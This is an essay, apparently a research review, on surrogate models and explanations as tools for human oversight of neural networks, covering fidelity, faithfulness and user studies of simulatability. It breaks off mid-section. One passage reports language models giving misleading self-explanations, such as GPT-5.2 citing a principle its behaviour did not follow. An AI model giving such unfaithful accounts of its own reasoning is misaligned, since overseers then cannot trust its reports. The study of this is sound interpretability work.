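# The value of approximately faithful surrogate models for human oversight

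## What is a surrogate model, and when is it approximately faithful?

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that imitates a complicated one. In machine learning, the complicated model is often a neural network, which computes its outputs from thousands or billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. The surrogate might be a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree. Someone overseeing the network, such as a bank examiner, studies the surrogate instead. The idea dates back at least to the mid-1990s, when Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a trained network into a decision tree.

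Almost no surrogate imitates its network perfectly. A person who studies an imperfect surrogate may learn a lot about the network, but may also come to believe things that are true only of the surrogate.

Let *f* be the network that people want to oversee (the audited network) and *g* the surrogate. To build *g*, a developer collects some inputs, runs *f* on each of them and fits *g* to the outputs. The developer doesn't use the true labels, which *f* itself learned to predict. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that one can directly reuse existing algorithms for learning trees and rule lists, with the network's outputs in place of the labels.

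Take an invented case. A bank has a network that reads forty fields of a loan application and outputs "approve" or "refuse". An auditor runs it on 10,000 old applications and fits a list of five rules to the decisions, to be read from the top until one applies:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
2. If debts exceed 45 percent of income, refuse.
3. If income exceeds £40,000, approve.
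4. If the applicant has held the same job for three years, approve.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

The auditor never looked at who repaid. The list describes the network's decisions, right or wrong.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is the degree to which the surrogate's outputs match the network's. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, it is a probability:

fidelity = P( g(x) = f(x) ), with x drawn from a stated distribution μ.

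In practice, people estimate fidelity by counting how often the surrogate and the original model agree on inputs that weren't used to fit the surrogate. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) does this for decision trees. If the five rules and the loan network agree on 940 of 1,000 fresh applications, fidelity is 94 percent and the fidelity gap is 6 percent. A surrogate is approximately faithful when the gap is small but not zero on the inputs tested.

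Where the output is a number, such as a price, exact agreement is too much to ask. A common substitute is R-squared, which Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, writes as

R² = 1 − E[ (f(x) − g(x))² ] / Var( f(x) ).

A score of 1 means the surrogate matches the network's outputs exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the network's average output.

Both formulas depend on μ, which is easy to forget when fidelity is reported as a single number. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 test applicants are self-employed and that 40 of the 60 disagreements fall among them. Fidelity is then 60 percent for the self-employed and about 98 percent for everyone else. At a lender where four applicants in five are self-employed, the same five rules and the same network would agree only about 68 percent of the time. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) expresses the overall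 error as an average of the errors in each region, weighted by how much of μ falls there. A region with little weight can therefore have large errors that barely change the total. In Burger's synthetic test, the error close to the input being explained was about twice the error over the whole neighbourhood. Eshbaugh found a similar unevenness in Californian house prices, where a linear surrogate had an R² of about 0.65 on homes from the middle of the income range and 0.29 on those from the poorest tenth.

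Fidelity also differs from accuracy, which compares a model with the world. Craven and Shavlik reported both. On a heart-disease dataset, the networks classified 84.5 percent of test patients correctly and the extracted trees 81.8 percent, while tree and network agreed on 94.1 percent. On a task of recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), the trees were right 87.6 percent of the time but agreed with the networks only 85.7 percent of the time. Because the task has two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so the reported averages imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on roughly 6 percent of the sequences. A biologist would welcome the tree's correct answers, but they are a problem for an overseer, who would never see these network errors by reading the tree.

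The two scores can differ by much more. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it with a fidelity of 0.92. Measured against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67, which is worse than the 0.78 of a linear model fitted directly to the data. The surrogate missed most of what made the network better than a linear model. Eshbaugh treats this as a limit on what we can learn from fidelity, and it is one for anyone who wants to learn about insurance costs. But an overseer wants to learn about the network, including its mistakes, so a surrogate that copies the mistakes is better than one that corrects them.

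### The main kinds of surrogate

A global surrogate imitates the network over its whole range of inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only near one input, usually a case someone wants explained.

Decision trees and rule lists are the usual global surrogates. TREPAN grows a tree by repeatedly expanding the node where a split could raise fidelity the most. It finds that node by multiplying, for each node, the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the original network disagree. An ordinary tree-learner runs short of data in the deeper branches, but TREPAN can generate new inputs that satisfy all the conditions along a branch and query the network about them, so it can base each split on as many examples as needed. Bastani and colleagues also query the original model on new inputs, but sample them differently.

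Additive models are another option. They have the form g(x) = α + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …, where α is a constant and each h is a smooth curve for a single feature. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes this form as flexible yet still interpretable. A reader can plot each curve and see, for example, how the predicted risk rises with age. The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue entry *Global Surrogates* gives additive models as an example of a model that can approximate a network's whole behaviour. A purely additive model cannot express interactions between features, such as a debt that matters only for applicants without a steady job.

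The best-known local method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It explains one output at a time:

1. Describe the input in terms a person can follow. For a text, this is a row of ones and zeros that records which words are present. For an image, the ones and zeros stand for patches of similar pixels.
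2. Make many altered copies of the input by deleting words, or greying out patches, at random.
3. Run the network on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, by the formula exp(−D²/σ²). The width σ sets how far "near" extends.
5. Fit a weighted sum of the features to the recorded outputs, so that close copies count for more than distant ones, and allow only a small number K of features to have a weight other than zero.

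The person then sees K words or patches, each with a weight showing how strongly it pushed the output one way or the other. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this method to a classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. "Posting" and "Host" were among the words with the most weight, though they come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. They warn that a feature can matter near one input and hardly at all elsewhere, so local fidelity does not imply global fidelity.

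Researchers who study language models use a more ambitious kind of surrogate, the replacement network, which stands in for part of the model's internal computation as well as its outputs. *Circuit Tracing*, for example, replaces some of the original layers with a more interpretable component called a cross-layer transcoder, and researchers then trace the computation through it. Such a replacement is far larger than a rule list, and people read only small pieces of it at a time.

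### Why simple surrogates lose fidelity

Most of these methods solve some version of the same problem, which is to find the *g* that minimises

(disagreement with f) + λ × (complexity of g),

where complexity might be the depth of a tree or the number of rules, and λ sets how much fidelity one will give up for simplicity. If the network's behaviour is intricate, the two terms pull against each other. A five-rule list has room for only so many exceptions, and a list of five hundred rules would fit better but nobody could hold it in mind. Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 internal nodes for this reason, and noted that in some domains only a very large tree would describe the network with high fidelity.

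In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the fidelity of local linear fits and ordinary decision trees dropped as the network being explained gained layers. A neural decision tree, which is more flexible but also more complicated, kept a strong fidelity score. A more complex surrogate can therefore preserve fidelity, but past some point it needs explaining too.

Another way to keep a surrogate both simple and faithful is to have it cover less of the input space. A boundary that curves a lot across the whole space may be almost straight within a small region, where a linear model can fit it well. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) treats coverage as a third quantity beside fidelity and complexity, and shows that narrowing the region allows a better fit at the same complexity, or the same fit with a simpler model. But a surrogate that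 holds only for applicants almost identical to one particular applicant is of little use for judging the network as a whole. Narrowing the region can also change the explanation. When Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted simple linear classifiers inside smaller and smaller circles around one input, the fit improved, but the weight on one feature went from positive to negative. Two readers given different circles could have drawn opposite conclusions about what that feature does, so a local explanation means little unless its region is stated. Yao and colleagues accordingly ask that anyone who presents one define the neighbourhood, report the fidelity within it and check whether a rerun gives the same result.

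Some differences between a surrogate and its model remain no matter how small the region, because the surrogate's features are too limited to capture what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A surrogate whose features are image patches can't express that rule, because the colour is everywhere in the image.

Exact copies exist in special cases. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that converts a forest of decision trees into a single tree with identical outputs. But even checking whether a given tree matches a given forest on every input is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

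### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Everything so far concerns outputs, but two sorting programs can put the same list in the same order by quite different procedures. Olah (2025) uses this comparison in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* to ask why a replacement network should have learned the original's mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives this worry some support. In its example, a small test network computed its answer through a chain of steps, but the replacement could match its behaviour by adding up single-step shortcuts.

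Researchers can test for this by copying an internal value from the network's run on one input into its run on another, then checking whether the simplified account predicts the new output. The share of correct predictions is called interchange-intervention accuracy, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes its use as a graded measure of faithfulness. The test requires access to the network's internals, which an outside auditor may not have. A surrogate described as approximately faithful because its fidelity gap is small has passed only the test on outputs.

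Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is *sufficiently* faithful to be useful than whether a method is faithful or not. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. A critic who looks for a counterexample will therefore find one, whatever the method, and they call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". The degree of faithfulness might vary between models and tasks, so that a method works for film reviews but fails for question answering. It might also vary across the input space, so that one can rely on an explanation for only some inputs. They left it to others to work out how to measure sufficient faithfulness.

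They also separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They write that the worst case may be that this explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) fills in some of what Jacovi and Goldberg left open. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found apparent brain activity that tracked the emotions in the pictures, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests. Interpretability methods have similarly produced tidy explanations for networks with random weights. The paper proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate and judging it only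 after the researcher has declared three things: the set of questions it must answer (and how often each comes up), the class of explanations allowed, and the measure of error. Ordinary fidelity is the case where each question has the form "what does the network output on x?" and the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If even the best explanation in the class has a high average error, the class is too simple for those questions. If several incompatible explanations do equally well, the researcher should report all of them.

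This seems the right way to make "sufficiently faithful" precise, though it does not settle which questions to ask. Researchers can pick questions that make their preferred method look good, and the paper requires only that they disclose the choice. The paper also excludes studies of what people understand from an explanation. For human oversight, the questions have to come from the overseer's task, and only experiments with people can show whether they understand the answers.

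### Three tasks and two errors

An overseer might use a surrogate to predict the network's outputs. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person already knows the output on one input and predicts how it would change if that input were edited. An explanation's simulatability is how well people do either task after studying it. An overseer might also use a surrogate to find flaws, such as reliance on message headers instead of meaning, or to decide whether to approve the network for use. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish that decision from trusting the network on a single case.

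The same gap can matter very differently to someone predicting the network's decisions and someone deciding whether to approve it. A person who applies the five loan rules correctly will predict the network's decision on 94 percent of applications like those in the test. But suppose the network refuses nearly everyone from one postcode, which supplies 2 percent of applications. The five rules do not mention postcodes, and they could miss all of these refusals and still match the network on 94 percent of applications. An examiner who finds the rules sensible and approves the network has false assurance, which is trust in a flawed network because its surrogate looks sound.

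The opposite error is a false alarm, where the surrogate shows a flaw that the network does not have. For example, the network might ignore how long applicants have held their jobs and instead use the age of their bank accounts, which tends to correlate with job tenure. An examiner who objects that rule 4 is unfair to people who change jobs would then be objecting to something the network does not do. This mistake is fairly easy to catch, since the examiner can run the network on pairs of applications that differ only in job tenure. The postcode problem is harder to catch, because the five rules give the examiner no reason to run the equivalent test.

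## Do surrogates help people predict what a network will do?

The 94 percent fidelity of the five loan rules is of full use only to a reader who applies them without a slip, and people do slip. Suppose a reader works out the surrogate's answer correctly with probability *r*, and the surrogate has fidelity *F*. If the output is yes or no, and the reader slips equally often whether the surrogate is right or wrong, the reader predicts the network correctly with probability

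rF + (1 − r)(1 − F),

where the second term covers the lucky cases in which a slip cancels out an error in the surrogate. With F = 0.94, a reader with r = 0.9 would be right about 85 percent of the time, and a reader with r = 0.6 about 59 percent. Even 85 percent is an improvement only if the reader would have done worse without the surrogate, and a loan officer who has watched the network make a hundred decisions might already guess quite well.

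Some user studies of surrogates measure only *r*. Bastani and colleagues showed people extracted decision trees and asked questions whose answers depended only on the tree's structure. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022), 24 participants answered questions about a display of extracted rules, such as which rule a particular node stood for, and most of them got everything right. So people can read a small surrogate, but neither study checked their answers against the original model's behavior on particular inputs. Participants could have scored just as well with a surrogate of very low fidelity.

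### What a sound test needs

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed simulation tests for explanations. In a simple version, a person sees an input and an explanation, then predicts the model's output. This is too easy with many explanation methods. For example, a LIME explanation usually comes with the network's predicted probability, so the person can read the answer without understanding the network.

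In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed a test with four controls that no earlier study had combined. The first was to separate explained inputs from tested inputs. In forward simulation, people predicted outputs only for inputs they had not seen explained. In counterfactual simulation, they predicted the output for an edited input and saw an explanation only of the original.

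They also measured how well people predicted the network's behavior after seeing the same examples without explanations. People can learn a lot about a network just by watching it, and without this baseline that learning would look like an effect of the explanations.

The third control accounts for what people already know about the task. If a network classifies 90 percent of film reviews correctly, anyone who can tell a positive review from a negative one will predict its output 90 percent of the time, with or without an explanation. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the network was wrong on half of them, and always giving the true answer would score only 50 percent. Because these inputs are unrepresentative, scores on them do not measure how often someone would predict the network correctly in ordinary use. This tradeoff seems worthwhile for oversight, since an overseer most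 needs to anticipate the network's mistakes.

Finally, participants had to answer every question. If they could have skipped questions, an explanation that covers only a few inputs would have looked excellent, because people would have answered only for those inputs.

Another way to deal with prior knowledge is to use a task where nobody has any. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave participants 20 training trials and 20 test trials on a task where neither domain knowledge nor visual intuition could help, so anyone who predicted above chance must have learned something about the decision rule. The study also asked participants to describe the rule, since someone may be able to predict a model without being able to say how.

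### Five explanation methods and 32 students

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students had to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both networks were right just over 80 percent of the time on test data.

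In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, the student saw an input, its true label, the network's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output on the edited version. The student then predicted again with an explanation of the original output. The gain from an explanation is the second score minus the first.

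Only two of the five methods, LIME and Anchor, are surrogates in the full sense. Anchor, a later method from LIME's developers, finds a local rule of the form "if these words are present, the network almost always gives this output". The Decision Boundary method shows a series of edits that ends in the network changing its output, so it records the network's own behaviour rather than imitating it. The Prototype method uses a neural network that classifies each input by its similarity to stored examples and explains the result by showing the closest one. The Composite method combines the other four, so it is part surrogate.

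The table below shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points. The columns for text and tables pool both kinds of test, and the columns for forward and counterfactual simulation pool both kinds of data.

| Method | Surrogate? | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Yes | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | Yes | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Decision Boundary | No | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
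| Prototype | No | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Composite | In part | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Without explanations, the students averaged about 63 percent on text and 71 percent on tables. Only two of the twenty changes are statistically distinguishable from zero: LIME on tables (p = 0.014) and Prototype in counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032). About one comparison in twenty would pass the usual 5 percent threshold even if no explanation helped, so neither result is strong on its own. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend roughly 8 to 13 points either side of each estimate, so a study of this size could also easily miss a real gain of five points. Hase and Bansal ask readers to treat the results cautiously.

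They attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone. This gives the explanations a little too much credit, because the students had also had more time with the same material. Practice would raise every gain. Since most of the gains are close to zero, practice probably had little effect, but it is another reason not to treat the 11.25 points as exact.

One plausible reason LIME would help with tables but not with text is that every census record has the same few fields. A student who learns from one explanation that education pushes the output up can apply that to the next record, but the words that mattered in one film review may not appear in the next fifteen.

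One test item shows how a local surrogate can succeed. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" in a review that also mentioned "a funny moment or two". LIME had put most of the positive weight on "funny" and "moment", which suggested that the output would stay positive, and it did. Five of six students with LIME or Prototype explanations predicted this correctly, up from three of six.

In the other, the edit turned "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" into "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the network switched from positive to negative. LIME had given five words tiny weights, so its explanation gave no reason to expect a switch. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" is enough for a positive output, but the edit had removed that word, and the rule doesn't cover reviews without it. Only seven of thirteen students predicted the switch.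 Anchor finds conditions that are sufficient for an output, but a person predicting the effect of an edit often needs to know which conditions are necessary.

Models that explain themselves can also give unfaithful explanations, so the Prototype result alone does not show that they are better than surrogates. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) examined image classifiers that explain their decisions through parts or prototypes. They processed each explained region separately so that no information could leak in from the rest of the picture. Accuracy on a bird dataset fell by 33 to 82 points, which means that the classifiers had relied heavily on evidence their explanations left out.

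Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME got the highest average rating on text, where it raised accuracy by less than one point. Across the counterfactual items, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points on tables. This doesn't prove that ratings are useless, but a developer who picks a surrogate because users like it has little reason to expect it to help them predict the system's behavior. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats an explanation's plausibility and utility as separate qualities that need separate tests.

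### A surrogate that helped people steer a network

Some of the students complained that they had forgotten what they learned from the explanations by the time they had to make predictions. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021). They recruited 173 people online to predict whether a classifier would label a hotel review genuine or fake. People can tell fake reviews from genuine ones only about 60 percent of the time, so participants had few useful preconceptions.

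Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews so that they would still remember what they had learned. For each review, they first guessed the classifier's output. Then they edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its original answer, without changing the experience the review described, and could watch the confidence change as they typed. Highlights marked the words that an explanation method rated as important, but only on training reviews. Participants averaged seven or eight edits per review, so a participant saw the classifier's output on about 225 different texts, far more than Hase and Bansal's students saw.

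One of the two classifiers was a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word. Participants who saw the weights predicted its output correctly 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 53.1 percent for those who saw none, a difference well within what chance could produce.

These weights are the model itself, so the fidelity gap was zero, yet people still could not predict the output. In the notation above, *F* was 1 and *r* was barely better than a coin toss. This is because a review may contain a hundred words or more, and nobody can add up a hundred weights in their head. Arora and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people could simulate a linear model of property prices with two features but not one with eight.

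The other classifier was BERT, a language model from Google, which Arora and colleagues trained further to detect fake reviews. Here they compared LIME with integrated gradients (a method that scores words by how sensitive the output is to them, without building a surrogate) and with a global surrogate. To build the global surrogate, they collected 13,700 more hotel reviews and fitted a linear model to BERT's outputs on them. The surrogate agreed with BERT on 88.2 percent of these reviews. One group of participants saw highlights based on the surrogate's weights. Another group saw the same highlights and a list of the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake".

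| Explanation during training | BERT's output predicted correctly | Drop in BERT's confidence, test reviews | Test reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| Surrogate's highlights | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| Surrogate's highlights and word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

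No group predicted BERT's output significantly better than the group without explanations, but people who had seen the word lists were much better at changing that output. After adjusting for which reviews each group received, Arora and colleagues estimate that the lists and highlights together lowered BERT's confidence by an extra 14.3 points (95 percent interval 8.7 to 19.9). For the highlights alone, the estimate is 5.0 points and the interval includes zero, so most of the evidence is for the lists.

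A computer running the surrogate would match BERT on about 88 percent of reviews like those collected, while people who had studied the surrogate matched BERT on 56 to 60 percent of the reviews in the experiment. The two sets of reviews differ, so the comparison is loose, but the surrogate's imperfect fidelity seems to account for roughly 12 points of lost accuracy and the difficulty of using it for another 30. A more faithful surrogate would have helped these participants little, though one they could remember might have helped more.

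The rough global surrogate probably beat local explanations of BERT's behaviour on each review partly because people had to apply what they learned to new reviews without highlights. A highlight applies only to the review it appears on, but the surrogate's list of 40 words applies to all of them. The list also includes words that are not in the review. LIME works by deleting words from a text, so it can show which words to remove but not which to add. Participants with word lists did use them to add words, and 18 percent of the insertions they made on test reviews contained a listed word.

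Errors in a surrogate also matter less for editing than for prediction. A person predicting BERT's output has to weigh all the evidence in a review correctly. Someone editing the review to push the output in one direction needs only a few words that have that effect, and can see immediately if one doesn't work and try another. A surrogate that is wrong about a fifth of its words would still be useful for editing.

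The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the surrogate from the effect of how it was presented. No group saw a list of important words drawn from LIME or integrated gradients, which might have worked just as well. Arora and colleagues also didn't report how faithful the LIME explanations were near each review, so those explanations may have been inaccurate as well as local. Still, it seems safe to say that a surrogate can give people real influence over a network's output even when it disagrees with the network on about one review in eight.

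A local surrogate can also help people predict a model's output, if the question suits it. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) asked 80 online workers whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature of an input rose, which is a narrow kind of counterfactual simulation. Workers with LIME explanations were right 69.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.6 percent for those with no explanation. Workers with scores from SHAP, a popular method that divides a model's output among its features, were right 41.4 percent of the time.

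The difference makes sense because a LIME weight describes roughly how the output changes as a feature changes near the input, which is what the workers had to predict. A positive SHAP score means that the feature's present value contributed to a high output, but increasing the feature might not raise the output further. Results among the LIME users varied a lot, and Chen and colleagues think that many but not all of them worked out how to use the weights. With only 20 workers in each group, the margin of error on the 69.4 percent figure is about 12 points.

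### Explanations that language models give of themselves

Since about 2024, much of the work on simulatability has moved to language models, which can explain their own answers. These self-explanations are not surrogates, because they aren't fitted to the model's outputs and can't be run on new inputs, so they have no fidelity in the sense used here. But researchers test them in the same way, and the results bear on how much an imperfect account of a model can help someone predict it.

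In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected self-explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. A typical question gave a short description of a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease. Five other language models served as predictors. Each saw the model's answer and predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar patients came from real datasets and differed from the original patient in at most two features, which avoided the garbled inputs that automatic editing had produced in Hase and Bansal's film reviews.

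If A₀ is accuracy without explanations and A₁ is accuracy with them, Mayne and colleagues score the explanations by

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the share of the remaining errors that the explanations remove. Going from 70 to 80 percent, for example, removes a third of the errors. By this measure self-explanations removed between 11 and 37 percent of errors, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The benefit varied a lot by subject, from 43 percent on a diabetes dataset to 6 percent on moral dilemmas.

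They then replaced each self-explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. Within each family of models, self-explanations removed 30 to 36 percent of errors and the borrowed ones 28 to 33 percent. Mayne and colleagues take the difference, which was consistent across families, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the borrowed explanations did nearly as well, so most of the benefit evidently came from having sensible reasons for the answer, whoever supplied them. A baseline with no explanation, like Hase and Bansal's, would not reveal this. A study of surrogates could include the same control by giving some participants a surrogate of a different network trained for the same task.

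Between 5 and 15 percent of the self-explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor who read them got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. But it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues on more general grounds that self-explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection. It adds that a model may give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input, which means its answers can't be perfectly predictable. Mayne and colleagues checked how much this mattered for two models by computing the score of an ideal predictor that always knows a model's most likely answer. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, this predictor would remove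 78 percent of errors, while the explanations removed 36 percent, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

The benefit is smaller when people do the predicting. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a related one. Accuracy was 61.4 percent without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4 percent with them, a difference of about 15 correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. A later section covers this kind of mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

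The participants also wrote down how they reached each prediction, and their notes help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. They added nothing when the new question was almost the same as the old one, since people could already guess that the answer would be the same. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned, people had to guess. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct first guess.

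*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), by the same researchers, compares self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. A SHAP-based method picked out the parts of a passage that most influenced a model's answer, and a template turned them into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". These attributions are closer to a surrogate than self-explanations are, because the scores come from altering the input and recording how the output changes. But readers get only the top-ranked pieces of text, not a model they can apply to the next question. The predictor was again a language model, GPT-5-mini, which predicted how three small open models would answer another question about the same passage.

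Naming the most influential sentence raised exact-match accuracy by 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential word changed it by at most about one point in either direction. When another language model rewrote the attributions in more fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points. These results are not encouraging for LIME-style explanations of text, which usually consist of single words, because single words may be too small a unit to help anyone predict what the model will do next.

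The models' own step-by-step reasoning helped most, raising the predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 points. But much of this gain came from information about the passage rather than the model. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B raised accuracy by 24 points when predicting that model, and by an average of 18 points when predicting the other two.

### Can a language model replace the human predictor?

Studies with people are slow and expensive, which is one reason Hase and Bansal's confidence intervals were so wide. Replacing the people with software would let researchers test many surrogates on thousands of inputs.

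Chen and colleagues proposed an early version called SimEvals. For each kind of explanation, they trained a small machine-learning model, the agent, on the same information a study participant would see, then checked how well it answered the questions the participant would be asked. If even an agent trained on a thousand examples can't use an explanation, people probably can't either. They meant SimEvals to help choose which explanations to study with people, not to replace those studies.

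On the census data, agents with LIME explanations predicted the network's outputs with 94 to 100 percent accuracy, depending on how many training examples they had. Agents with Anchor explanations reached 89 to 95 percent, and agents with no explanations reached 82 to 89 percent. The order was the same for Hase and Bansal's students, who reached about 82 percent with LIME, 76 percent with Anchor and 71 percent with no explanations.

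The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues gave each agent an explanation of the same input whose output it had to predict, which Hase and Bansal's first control rules out. The weights in a LIME explanation largely determine the network's output, so an agent might reach 100 percent by learning to add them up. The students in the forward test never saw an explanation of a tested input, and the students' figures also combine forward and counterfactual simulation. The experiment on rising and falling outputs avoids this problem because the explanation is of the original input and the question is about a change to it. The agents and the workers both did much better with LIME than with anything else, but the agents reached 93 percent after only four examples, while the workers averaged 69 percent after 15. Agents show what information an explanation contains, which is an upper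 limit on what people might get from it.

Language models could be a closer match to people, since they read the same words and need no special training. In their study of self-explanations, Hong and Roth asked two language models the same kind of questions as their human participants. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. Abstention may explain part of the difference, because the language models first had to decide whether the answer could be inferred, while the people had to guess every time. But on the questions that both answered, the language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60 percent of the time. Coin-tossing would give 50 percent agreement on these yes-or-no questions, so the language model is a poor stand-in for people.

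In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found that a language model can also score well without using the explanation. They asked four language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with several types of explanation, including LIME, which uses a surrogate. They balanced the test inputs by whether the classifier was right, as Hase and Bansal had done.

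The simulators already matched the classifier on more than 70 percent of inputs in several datasets when given only a task description and the class names. Balancing should have prevented this, because the classifier was right on only half of the inputs, so a simulator that always gave the true label would match it 50 percent of the time. To reach 70 percent, a simulator has to match at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors. Apparently language models and text classifiers tend to get the same inputs wrong, so a simulator can predict some of the classifier's errors by making them too.

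Adding explanations changed few of the predictions. Explanations slightly improved the predictions of three of the four simulators and worsened those of Llama-3.1-8B. One comparison suggests that the content of the explanations mattered little. To explain how a classifier recognised dentists' biographies, one method produced the words "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" and another produced "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Both methods scored 0.712 when averaged over the set of professions that included dentists. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

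Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" and "Class 2" prevents the simulator from solving the task directly, but Poché and colleagues show that it creates another shortcut. They invented a worthless explanation that only names the predicted class, for example by giving the concept "surgeon" for Class 0. When the class names were hidden, this explanation outscored every real method because it revealed which class each label stood for. A surrogate could earn a high score in the same way without describing anything particular to the network.

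Explanations sometimes helped the simulators, most clearly on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators could not do well by themselves. Poché and colleagues therefore recommend testing on difficult or unfamiliar tasks. They also recommend adding test inputs on which the classifier errs, using several different simulators, and including a deliberately worthless explanation for comparison. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning. Larger models may make better use of a surrogate, but they will also be better at solving the task without it, so a higher score alone will not show which ability has improved.

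## Do surrogates help people find bugs and biases?

One suspicious rule in a surrogate is enough to start an investigation, so a reader may find something wrong with a network even if they can't predict most of its outputs. The rule might be a false alarm, so somebody has to test the network itself. In the best-known cases where a readable model exposed a problem, how thoroughly people tested the network varied widely. In two of those cases, the readable model wasn't a surrogate of the network.

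### Snow, wolves and newsgroup headers

Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression to distinguish wolves from huskies using features from Google's Inception image network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. This confirmed the flaw before anyone saw an explanation of the classifier's predictions.

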